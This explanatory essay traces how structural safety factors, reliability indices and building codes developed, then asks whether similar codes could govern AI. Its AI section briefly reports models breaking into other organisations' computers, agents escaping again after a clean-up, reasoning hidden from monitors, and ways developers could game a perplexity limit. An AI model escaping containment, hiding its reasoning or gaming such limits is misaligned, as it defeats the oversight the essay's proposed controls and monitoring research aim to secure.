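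The safety factor can be even more misleading when one load holds a structure down and another lifts it. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (National Bureau of Standards, 1980) gives the example of a wall whose weight compresses it with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch, while the wind pulls one edge apart with 500. The wall can resist a net pull of 200 and faces only 100, so it seems to have a safety factor of 2. But if the wind force rises by just 20%, to 600, the net pull reaches 200 and the wall cracks. According to the report, investigators blamed this effect for the collapse of three cooling towers at Ferrybridge, England, in a gale in 1965.

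### The reliability index

Several disasters made American engineers less willing to rely on judgment. Hurricane Camille in 1969 and the San Fernando earthquake in 1971 wrecked buildings, and in January 1978 the roof of the Hartford Civic Arena collapsed after a winter storm. In the summer of 1979 Ellingwood and three other specialists met at the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, to work out new rules for the national standard on building loads. They published their proposals in June 1980.

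They started from a simple definition. A structure fails if its strength, *R*, is less than the load on it, *Q*. Nobody knows either number exactly, so the engineers treat each as a random quantity with a mean (μ) and a standard deviation (σ), which measures how widely the values spread. The reliability index, β, is the average margin between strength and load divided by the standard deviation of that margin:

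β = (μ*R* − μ*Q*) / √(σ*R*² + σ*Q*²)

If a beam's strength has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 12, and its load has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 16, the average margin is 150 − 80 = 70. The margin's standard deviation is √(144 + 256) = √400 = 20, so β is 70/20 = 3.5. If strength and load both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the probability that the margin falls below zero is about 2 in 10,000.

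The old approach would have shown only that the beam was, on average, about 1.9 times (150/80) as strong as it needed to be. Doubling both standard deviations would leave that ratio unchanged, but it would lower β to 1.75 and raise the probability of failure to about 4 in 100.

These probabilities depend on the extremes of the curve, where engineers have hardly any data. Hansson points out that engineers often can't tell from tests of a material which of two standard curves fits it, even when the curves differ greatly there. If the strength and load in the example follow lognormal distributions, which are slightly lopsided, the same means and standard deviations give a failure probability of about 13 in 10,000 instead of 2 in 10,000. The 1980 report therefore calls such figures "notional" and recommends them mainly for comparing one design with another.

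β also measures only how likely a failure is, and *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design* (2025) criticizes it for ignoring how bad the failure would be. Code writers can partly correct for this by choosing a higher target where more is at stake. In an earlier proposal for steel buildings, two engineers had set the failure probability for connections about 300 times lower than for beams, because a failed connection is so serious and a stronger one costs so little. The 1980 report describes that choice as arbitrary.

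### From the theory to a rule

Designers do not have to calculate β. The code gives them a rule called load and resistance factor design, which multiplies each expected load by a load factor, usually above 1, and the calculated strength by a resistance factor below 1. For a floor beam that has to carry the weight of the building (*D*, for dead load) and of the people and furniture in it (*L*, for live load), the 1980 proposal was

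1.2*D* + 1.6*L* ≤ φ*R*ₙ

where *R*ₙ is the strength calculated from the standard formulas and φ is the resistance factor. One of Ellingwood's three colleagues, Theodore Galambos, uses 0.85 for steel beams in *Load and Resistance Factor Design*. If the dead load is 50 and the live load 30, the left side is 60 + 48 = 108, and the beam needs a calculated strength of at least 108/0.85, or 127. If the two loads are the other way round, the total is still 80, but the beam needs a strength of 136, because more of the load is hard to predict.

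Other combinations cover snow, wind and earthquakes. They assume that one load peaks while the others are at more ordinary levels, because designing for the worst wind and the largest crowd in 50 years at once would be wasteful. When wind is at its peak, for example, the designer multiplies the live load by only 0.5.

Galambos compares the old and new rules for a real steel beam. The traditional method in the 1978 code would have led to a beam weighing 62 pounds per foot, with a reliability index (β) of 5.6. The new rule allowed a beam of 50 pounds per foot, with a β of 3.5, so the traditional method used almost a quarter more steel than the new target required. However, an alternative method in the 1978 code already allowed the lighter beam.

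To find the factors, the team calculated the ideal strength for many mixtures of load, then searched for the fixed set of factors that came closest to those ideals overall. The best factor for dead load was about 1.1, but they doubted that the profession would accept a figure that low, so they used 1.2.

### Calibration to past practice

The team still needed a target for β and could not derive one from theory, so it calculated β for ordinary beams, columns and walls designed under the existing codes. The value was typically about 3.0 for dead load combined with live load or snow, 2.5 when the combination included wind, and 1.75 when it included an earthquake. The team adopted these three figures as its targets. In this step, called calibration, code writers choose new margins that reproduce the reliability of structures people already consider acceptable.

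The report suggests that the lower figures for wind and earthquakes may not reflect a real difference, because the calculation leaves out walls and cladding, which help a frame resist the wind. The team set out several ways to resolve the discrepancy, including stricter rules for wind and earthquakes, and left the choice to the profession.

American bridge engineers followed the same procedure for the code they published in 1994. Dennis Mertz, who worked on its calibration, explains in ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008) that they analyzed a sample of bridges built to the previous rules. The probability that a given member, such as a single beam, would fail averaged about 2 in 10,000, so they made that the target, which is a β of 3.5. The calculation used the heaviest loads expected in 75 years, so the probability refers to a bridge's lifetime rather than a single year.

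| β | Notional probability of failure | Where engineers found or used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 in 100 | Members of some existing short bridges |
| 1.75 | 4 in 100 | 1980 target for earthquakes |
| 2.5 | 6 in 1,000 | 1980 target for wind |
| 3.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1980 target for dead load with live load or snow |
| 3.5 | 2 in 10,000 | Target for new American bridges |

Nobody considers the short bridges in the first row unsafe, Mertz notes, although the row would be alarming if taken literally. One reason is that β describes single members, and when one girder weakens, the deck can pass its load to the girders beside it. The chance that excessive load will bring down a whole bridge of this kind is therefore probably much lower than 2 in 10,000.

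Calibration takes its target level of safety from earlier bridges, whose designers had chosen their factors by judgment, so Mertz admits that the level is "still relatively subjective". There is a good argument for using those bridges as the standard, since millions of people had driven over them for decades and few had failed. That record is better evidence than any committee's opinion about acceptable risk. Later guidance from the National Academies recommends the same starting point, along with attention to cost and to the consequences of failure. The new code also makes the level of safety more consistent across different kinds of bridge. But a good record over a few decades is little evidence of how a bridge would withstand a storm that comes once in 500 years, and no evidence of how safe a kind of structure that nobody has built yet would be.

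The data behind the bridge code were uneven too, with better figures for materials than for traffic. In an example from ASPIRE, reinforcing bars with an official strength of 60,000 pounds per square inch average about 68,400 in laboratory tension tests, with a standard deviation of about 5,500. *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code* (Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues, 2007) explains that nobody had reliable figures for American trucks in the 1980s, so the code writers used a survey of 9,250 trucks in Ontario. They treated it as two weeks of traffic and extrapolated to 75 years, nearly 2,000 times as long. They also had to assume that maintenance would keep every bridge at its original strength and that trucks would not get heavier.

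### What codes add to the formulas

The formulas assume that the builder uses the material the designer specified and puts it in the right place. Much of a building code and related law exists to ensure that builders do this.

Contractors must use materials that meet a standard, and laboratories test samples. The American concrete code, for example, sets its acceptance tests so that less than 10% of the concrete should fall below the specified strength. In the United States a licensed engineer must sign the design of most large buildings and can lose the licence for negligence. Local officials check the drawings and visit the site.

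Inspection catches some mistakes. In *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, Terwel, Boot and Nelisse examined 189 confidential reports of errors in Dutch construction, most of them from local building inspectors. In 84% of cases, the error caused no damage because somebody noticed it in time. The reports include only errors that someone found, so they don't show how many the inspectors missed.

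Codes also encourage redundancy, so that a structure can survive the loss of one part. Hansson argues for redundancy using the example of a ship that seems almost unsinkable. A risk analysis puts the cost of lifeboats at more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson would fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude for similar reasons that engineers should use probabilities alongside safety factors.

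Committees revise building codes, often after a disaster. A revision can prevent another failure of the same kind, but several different kinds of failure led to the best-known revisions.

### Stretching a successful design

In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of structural accidents that paid particular attention to a series of large metal bridges. Each had belonged to a type that engineers had been building successfully for years. The engineer Sean Brady summarizes the causes:

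| Bridge | Type | What the designers had underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, England, 1847 | Cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties | Sideways twisting of the beams |
| Tay, Scotland, 1879 | Iron truss | The force of the wind |
| Quebec, Canada, 1907 | Steel cantilever | Buckling of compressed members |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States, 1940 | Suspension | Movement of the deck in the wind |
| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia, 1970 | Steel box girder | Small irregularities, and stresses left by welding, that made thin plates buckle |

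Sibly and Walker concluded that the engineers had generally provided the strength that accepted methods required. They attributed the failures to the "unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". A factor that hardly mattered in small bridges of a given type became decisive as engineers made them longer and lighter. The Dee Bridge had the longest span of its type, almost 100 feet. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian, recounts in American Scientist (2004) that the official who passed it in 1846 disliked the design and more or less admitted to approving it because so many similar bridges were standing.

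The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had more warning than most, because wind had been wrecking suspension bridges since 1818. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures in the mid-nineteenth century and added stiff trusses and diagonal cables to steady the deck. This worked so well that later engineers stopped worrying about the wind. They decided the diagonal cables were unnecessary, and in the 1930s they made decks steadily thinner and narrower. Several of the new bridges moved noticeably in the wind. Engineers tied them down with extra cables but couldn't agree on where to attach them, because nobody fully understood the motion.

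Leon Moisseiff wanted a slender, elegant bridge at Tacoma. Its main span was more than half a mile long, 72 times the width of the deck. That ratio was more than twice that of the George Washington Bridge in New York. Each foot of deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds, compared with 31,000 for the New York bridge. On 7 November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, the deck twisted and broke apart in a 42-mile-per-hour wind.

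Investigators of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse found that the design had followed the accepted practice of the time, which treated wind as a steady sideways push. The bridge was strong enough to resist a much harder push than it got that day. But as the light deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around it in a way that twisted it further. A larger factor of safety against the steady push would not have dealt with this, and neither would a reliability index (β) calculated from the same push, because the index can cover only the kinds of failure included in its equation. When engineers rebuilt the bridge, they included stiffening trusses, and they began to study how long, slender structures behave in moving air.

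*Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) lists the conditions that Sibly found before each collapse: longer spans, more slender designs, growing confidence in analysis, or lower factors of safety, and usually more than one at once. These are sensible warning signs, but Sibly chose bridges that had failed, and some successful bridges would have shown the same signs. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record span when it opened in 1931, and it is still in use. The Tay Bridge fits the pattern less well, since its spans were no longer than others of the time and the official inquiry found it badly designed, built and maintained.

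The failures came about 30 years apart, a pattern that has received more attention than it deserves. Sibly and Walker offered the interval only as a point for discussion. One explanation is that 30 years is about one professional generation, long enough for engineers to forget why their predecessors had been careful. In the 1990s Petroski extended the series and suggested that a cable-stayed bridge might fail around 2000, but none did. Petroski then counted two footbridges as part of the pattern, one in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which closed soon after opening because they swayed as people walked on them. They resemble the earlier cases because designers had never had to consider the sideways force of people walking. But neither bridge collapsed, and the prediction is fairly easy to fulfil if swaying counts as failure.

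### A rule with too few tests behind it

In the steel frames that Californian engineers used to resist earthquakes, the beams were supposed to bend and absorb energy while the joints held. The usual joint had welds along the top and bottom of the beam and bolts in the middle. Laboratory tests in the 1960s and 1970s had gone reasonably well, and the building code came to accept this joint as a standard detail, so designers could use it without testing it again.

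The beams in those tests were fairly small. To save money, designers later put fewer rigid joints in each building and made the beams and columns much bigger. After the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on 17 January 1994, inspectors found cracked joints in more than 100 steel-framed buildings, some of them almost new. None of the buildings collapsed, and fireproofing and plaster hid many of the cracks, so some owners discovered them only by chance.

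Laboratories then tested full-size joints made in the old way, and many cracked before the beams had bent much. The causes included brittle weld metal, notches left by welding, and beam steel that was often stronger than its official grade. Extra strength raises β for a beam on its own, but in these frames it meant that the beams did not yield when they were supposed to, so the welds had to take more force.

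Officials withdrew the standard joint from the code within months, and a federally funded research programme spent six years finding replacements. A new type of joint for the most demanding frames now has to survive repeated bending at close to full size in a laboratory before designers can use it. Those tests also limit the size of beam engineers may use with the joint.

### An event nobody had included

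Early on 16 May 1968, a tenant on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a new 22-storey block of flats in east London, struck a match to light the stove. The match ignited gas that had leaked from a faulty connection, and the explosion blew out the walls of the flat. The block was built from large concrete panels, and those walls supported the flats above. The floors above fell, and their weight brought down the floors beneath, until one whole corner of the building had collapsed. Four people died, but the tenant survived.

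The explosion was not especially powerful. A public inquiry found that the building had met the regulations, but that neither the regulations nor the codes behind them required designers to consider what would happen if a wall were lost. Even if each panel was strong enough for its intended weight and wind loads, the loss of one could cause others to fall in turn. Calculating a separate β for every panel would not have exposed the problem, because it lay in how the panels depended on one another.

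In 1970 the government changed the regulations for buildings of five storeys or more. Designers had to show that the loss of any one structural part would cause only limited damage, or make that part strong enough to withstand a pressure of 34 kilopascals, roughly that of a gas explosion. The first option is valuable because it doesn't depend on predicting the cause. The building should survive losing a wall to a gas explosion, a lorry or a bomb. The 1980 National Bureau of Standards report also listed the spread of a local failure among the kinds of collapse a code should address.

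When workers took Ronan Point apart in 1986, they found that the builders had stuffed some of the joints between panels with newspaper instead of proper mortar. The building also did not match its drawings, and a rule about explosions would not have corrected that.

### Grenfell Tower

A fire that began in a kitchen in Grenfell Tower, in west London, on 14 June 2017 killed 72 people. It spread up and around the building through cladding that contractors had added in a recent refurbishment. The cladding panels had two thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

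English law required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". In 2019 the public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire found that the tower's walls did not. The law left the details of how to comply to official guidance, which was defective. The guidance relied partly on a rating called Class 0, which was based on small-scale tests of a panel's surface and gave little indication of how the plastic inside would burn. Similar panels had burned violently in a large-scale test for the government in 2001, but the government neither published the result nor tightened the guidance.

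In its 2024 final report, the inquiry also blamed the companies and officials who were supposed to apply the rules. It accused the firms that made and sold the panels and insulation of "systematic dishonesty". The panel maker had concealed poor results for the form of the panel used on most of the tower. An insulation company had added fire-resistant boards to a test wall and left them out of its description of the test. The architects, the main contractor and the cladding firm each treated fire safety as somebody else's responsibility, and the council's inspectors did not check the design properly.

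The tower had nearly all the protections that a code adds to its formulas, including certified products, professional design and official approval. But the checks were not independent, because each party relied on the others' checks. Inspectors and designers trusted the certificates, which depended on what the manufacturers had chosen to disclose.

### The mistakes that β leaves out

Most structural failures resemble Grenfell or the joints at Ronan Point more than Tacoma Narrows. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, report that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error. *Influence of human error on structural reliability* also finds that mistakes in design and construction cause far more failures than extreme loads or weak materials do.

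The safety factors in modern codes cover ordinary variation in loads and materials but mostly leave out these mistakes. Kulicki and colleagues mention one exception, the allowance for variation in a bridge's own weight, which includes something for human error. Suppose the 2 in 10,000 chance of failure for a bridge member were exactly right for everything except mistakes. If mistakes caused 60% of all failures, the true figure would be 5 in 10,000, and if they caused 90%, it would be 20 in 10,000.

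A margin can absorb a small mistake. In the earlier example, with an average strength of 150 and an average load of 80, an error that made the beam 20% weaker would cut β from 3.5 to 2 and raise the probability of failure to about 2 in 100. An error that halved the strength would bring the average strength below the average load, and about 60% of such beams would fail. Designers could protect against an error that large only by making every beam far stronger, and having someone check the drawings is much cheaper. Thorburn and MacArthur complained in 1993 that too much attention to safety factors "disguises the real risk of failure", which in their view comes from gross errors in design and construction.

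Terwel and colleagues combined 741 Dutch cases from three collections of newspaper reports, arbitration cases and confidential error reports. Most were due to human error. On average, about 35% of the failures began in the design phase, 30% in construction, and 10% in use and maintenance. These shares varied a good deal by source. Design accounted for 61% of the confidential reports but only 15% of the newspaper cases, presumably because reporters seldom hear about errors corrected on paper. An older study of 800 failures from insurance companies' files concluded that effective checking could have prevented many of them.

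One of the Dutch cases shows how ordinary such errors can be. In 2003 five balconies of a new apartment building in Maastricht collapsed and killed two people. The designers had moved a supporting column towards the edge of the balcony for appearance, so it stood on a small concrete ridge. The lowest slab was then made thinner during construction to save money. Workers noticed cracks and fitted a steel support, but nobody investigated further. The ridge gave way and the balconies above came down with it. A court fined the engineer responsible for the design €22,500 for not checking the detail.

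Ren and colleagues think that investigations often stop too early, at "human error". The percentages are high partly because investigators record that someone made a mistake and don't ask why it seemed reasonable at the time, or why no one caught it. Tight schedules, small budgets for checking and confusion about who is responsible all make mistakes more likely, and a code can do little about them.

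In 2011 part of the roof of a football stadium in Enschede collapsed during construction, killing two workers. The structure was still missing essential connecting bars, and workers had removed temporary braces to make room for safety nets. The schedule was tight, and the firms checked less because they had built an earlier extension together successfully and trusted one another. The Dutch Safety Board found nothing new in the causes and doubted that the industry was learning from its failures.

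## Design rules and technical standards for AI

The rule for a floor beam compares the load the beam has to carry with the load it can bear. Safety factors on each side add a margin, and decades of standing buildings suggest that the margin is big enough. A building code for AI would likewise need a measure of the demand on a system, a measure of its capacity in comparable units, and a margin between them that people have good reason to trust.

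Suppose a developer expects attackers to spend 1,000 skilled hours trying to get instructions for a weapon out of a new model. A code might require the model's guardrails to withstand 5,000 hours of attack by hired experts before release, a safety factor of 5. But hours of attack don't add up the way tonnes of snow on a roof do, because one new trick can defeat in minutes a guardrail that withstood months of older ones. There is also no long record of earlier models to show whether a factor of 5, or even 50, would be enough.

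### Standards for managing AI

In *Repurposing the Wheel*, Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) distinguish documentary standards, which set out an approved way to carry out a process, from measurement-based standards, which define a quantity such as the kilogram. They think widely accepted measures for AI are hard to develop because people don't agree on what counts as AI. The best-known AI standards are documentary and mostly cover management.

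The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. An organisation that adopts it must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Outside auditors can then certify its management system. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may fail, so two companies could hold the same certificate even if one company's model failed much more often than the other's.

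The US standards agency NIST released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Each organisation picks its own metrics and decides how much risk to tolerate. A building code leaves engineers less discretion, because it sets the snow load a roof must be designed to carry instead of letting them choose how to measure snow and how much risk of collapse to accept.

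Process rules can still prevent harm, since most structural failures begin with human mistakes that somebody could have caught. Aviation depends heavily on such rules. Testing can't confirm that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours, so its developers follow a standard called DO-178C. It requires them to document the software throughout its life and to trace each requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it. No one can trace requirements this way in a neural network, because its developers didn't write its billions of parameters to meet separate requirements.

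European standards will carry more legal weight. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to supply the detail. Once the Commission formally recognises a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements the standard covers.

The committees missed their original deadline of spring 2025. That October they released a draft on quality management, prEN 18286, for public comment, and aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, the full set is unfinished. The delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. The standards cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Developers of general-purpose models have a voluntary code of practice instead.

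Technical standards are normally slow to draft. Narayanan and colleagues report that a US workplace safety standard can take 10 to 12 years, whereas ChatGPT is only four years old.

### Building codes for AI and legal protection

PYMNTS's *Proposal Calls for Treating Digital Platform Design Standards Like Physical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a proposal, published by Tech Policy Press the same year, to treat large social media and AI systems like critical infrastructure. Companies would disclose a blueprint of their system's design and install the equivalent of a flight recorder, and independent inspectors would check the data against a standard. Technical bodies would write the standards, as the International Code Council does for buildings, and governments would decide whether to make them compulsory. Companies that complied could get some legal protection.

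The proposal fits social networks better than AI models. Engineers can count the connections in a network and measure how fast a post spreads through it, so a committee could set a limit on either. It is much less clear what the committee would measure in a chatbot. Legal protection also makes a weak standard more dangerous, because companies have less reason to do more than it requires. The cladding on Grenfell Tower showed how badly a defective test can mislead the people who rely on it.

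Voluntary standards may already matter in American courts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that judges often look at customs and standards when deciding whether a company was negligent. If a developer ignored NIST's framework and its model hurt someone, the victim's lawyer could argue that a careful company would have followed it. The paper says at one point that voluntary standards "already carry legal force", but the phrase it uses elsewhere, "potential legal weight", is more accurate.

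The main example is a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. A company can therefore follow its industry's usual practice and still lose in court. Judge Learned Hand, who decided the case, later put the reasoning into a formula: a precaution is due when its cost is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a $1,000 radio removes a 1 in 100 chance of losing a $500,000 cargo, it prevents an expected loss of $5,000, so the owner should buy it. The formula is hard to apply to rare AI failures because nobody knows their probability.

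Kierans and colleagues also suggest capping a company's liability if a federal body certifies its safety practices. They borrow the idea from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the US nuclear industry must pay after an accident. They acknowledge that a cap on payments does not limit the damage.

### Perplexity as a limit

Laws already set thresholds on one measurable quantity, the amount of computation used to train a model. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold. Developers have learned to get more from each operation, so a fixed threshold now misses models that its drafters would probably have wanted to include.

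In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure closer to what a model can do. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Testers then show it new text and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln *p* over all the tokens is called the loss, and

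perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the model gave the four tokens in a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. News reports call these figures perplexity, but they must be losses, since perplexity can't be lower than 1.

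Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea a week later in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

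In building-code terms, perplexity measures part of the demand, because a more capable model is harder to control. The capacity is people's ability to monitor the model. The proposal has no unit for that, so nobody can calculate a margin. Calibration would not help much either, because it needs a record of reliability. Bridge engineers could copy the reliability of bridges that had stood for decades, but AI models have no such record, and some recent ones have broken into other organisations' computers. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

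Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the losses of Anthropic's own models. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The last column shows Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

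| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule forbidding models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his proposal, which is one reason he asked for other measurements too.

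In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much these advances matter by fitting a line to 19 models whose weights anyone can download. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year on the capability index, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A cap on perplexity would therefore have cut the rate of progress by about half at most (the 95% confidence interval for the remaining speed is 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the figure transfers neatly to the leading companies' models. A cap would also give those companies more reason to invest in reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Kaplan warned of this shift because reinforcement learning has safety problems of its own.

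Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any token containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. A developer could make the change harder to spot by training a model with a loss of 0.80 to give 1 token in 100 a probability of two in a billion. Each of those tokens would contribute about 20 to the total, raising the loss to 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 20, or about 0.99. This would make the model look much weaker while leaving it nearly as useful.

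Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would catch crude tricks, but a company might have honest reasons to change how it divides text into tokens, and that change would also affect the score. They support the limit anyway, because some delay is better than none and the companies could improve the rule later. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better training methods during the pause and then use them all at once when it ended.

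Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The monitor tests are the most like a building code because they compare the model with the safeguard that has to contain it, but they don't establish how large the margin between the two should be.

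### Rules for the systems around a model

Engineers can already write checkable rules for the computers, networks and accounts that a model uses. The table lists some possible rules and the 2026 incidents they address.

| Rule | What an inspector could do | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| A model in a hacking test cannot reach the internet | Try to connect from inside the test system | Hugging Face, and the break-ins by Anthropic's models |
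| The company records every action where the model cannot alter the record, and reviews it within a day | Perform some forbidden actions and see whether staff notice | The Medicare portal, where OpenAI took about two months to notice |
| An authorised person can stop every copy within a set time | Hold unannounced drills | OpenAI's agents, which escaped again two days after a clean-up |

A stop control can have a calculated safety margin. Suppose 700 agents are each sending 100 requests a minute to someone else's server, and an order to stop takes five minutes to take effect. The agents will send another 350,000 requests in that time. If the server can handle only 100,000 before it fails, the operator has to stop the agents within about 86 seconds. A code could leave a margin by requiring operators to stop them within 30 seconds.

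Unlike snow on a roof, an agent can search these controls for weaknesses. One with good hacking skills may find a way out that the inspector missed, so the inspector has to be at least as skilled as the model and repeat the test when the model improves. Access limits also can't prevent harm that passes through a permitted channel, such as bad medical advice to a user. Many customers want agents because they can use email, files and websites, so a strict limit would make them much less useful.

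### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Engineers can make the software around a model safer by proving that it lacks certain faults. Such proofs used to take years of expert work, but in October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code, the instructions that a chip runs.

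The work began with existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Software converted each test into a mathematical statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proofs for the proof checker Rocq and found hundreds of bugs along the way, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

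There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs of that size, so a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of them, and rare crashes are still possible even after many tests without a crash. A proof rules out all crashes, as long as its assumptions hold.

The guarantee is quite narrow. It applies to single-threaded test programs compiled for RISC-V chips, which most servers don't use. It covers only the parts of a library that the test program runs, and it rules out only memory errors, in which a program reads or writes where it shouldn't. A library could pass and still return the wrong answer every time. Claude separately proved a stronger result, that a compression routine in the Linux kernel matches its published specification.

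Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, explain why engineers have to read the statement as well as check the proof. In one example, an AI system had to translate a deliberately false claim into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared *x* to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Since anything follows from an impossible premise, the false claim became provable. Claude's library proofs are less prone to this problem because the statements came from tests that people were already using, and the proofs are about the compiled code itself, not an AI's description of it.

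### The model itself

Unlike a memory error, harmful advice has no exact definition. To prove that a model never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm for every question a person might ask. They would also need a way to reason about the network that takes less work than running it on every possible input.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have been looking for such a theory. Anthropic's team spent years trying to break networks into understandable components and describe how they work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on safety work likely to be useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already given up its most ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks, as Smith and colleagues explain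 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Both parts of the original programme have to succeed, because a list of a network's components does not show what the network will do, just as a list of a bridge's beams does not show whether the bridge will stand. A network with a million components would have about 500 billion possible pairs, not counting larger groups. An engineer can ignore most such combinations in a steel frame because theory shows which parts push on which, but nobody has an equivalent theory for a large language model.

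Lindsey also gives more urgent reasons for the change. Developers have relied on reading what models write while they reason, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic's team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company already uses monitors based on them. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

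## Whether these institutions really replaced theory

The hope of making AI safe without fully explaining it draws on a claim about the history of drugs and structures. The claim is easier to test as an argument with four premises:

1. People lacked a theory of how drugs and structures worked.
2. Drugs and structures became acceptably safe anyway.
3. Trials, harm reporting and design rules made them safe.
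4. These institutions did so without supplying the missing theory.

### How much theory was missing

Calling building codes a substitute for theory understates how much theory structural engineers had. By the time they wrote modern codes, they could calculate the forces in a frame, though they occasionally missed a whole kind of behaviour, as at Tacoma Narrows. Medieval masons are a better example of builders who managed without theory.

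Drug researchers knew less, but they did have some theory to guide them. Howick (2011) points out in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* that pharmacologists understand fairly well how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and removes a drug. Toxicologists therefore know to watch the liver and kidneys. Many new drugs also work much like earlier ones. According to *How were new medicines discovered?*, only 75 of the 259 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008 were the first to work in their particular way.

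Sometimes researchers had a specific warning that a drug might cause harm. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone belongs to a family of drugs that can each change the activity of dozens of genes, which is a good reason to expect side effects. Stegenga (2016) reports in *Hollow Hunt for Harms* that drugs of this family had caused tumours and heart damage in rodents before researchers tried them in people.

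Researchers could use such knowledge to decide where to look for harm, but not to predict whether a particular drug would cause it. In the first human trial of the drug TGN1412, investigators gave six men 1/500 of the dose that had appeared safe in animals. Within about two days, all six had multiple organ failure. Howick mentions a chart of the body's chemical pathways with 49 explanatory notes, some of which mark steps that are still unknown. It is more accurate to call the theory incomplete than missing.

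### Whether the products became acceptably safe

People judge old products by the ones that lasted, such as the cathedrals that stayed up and the drugs that regulators left on the market. Removing bad products is part of what these institutions are for, so a good set of survivors may be a sign of success, but regulators can remove a product only if somebody has noticed the harm.

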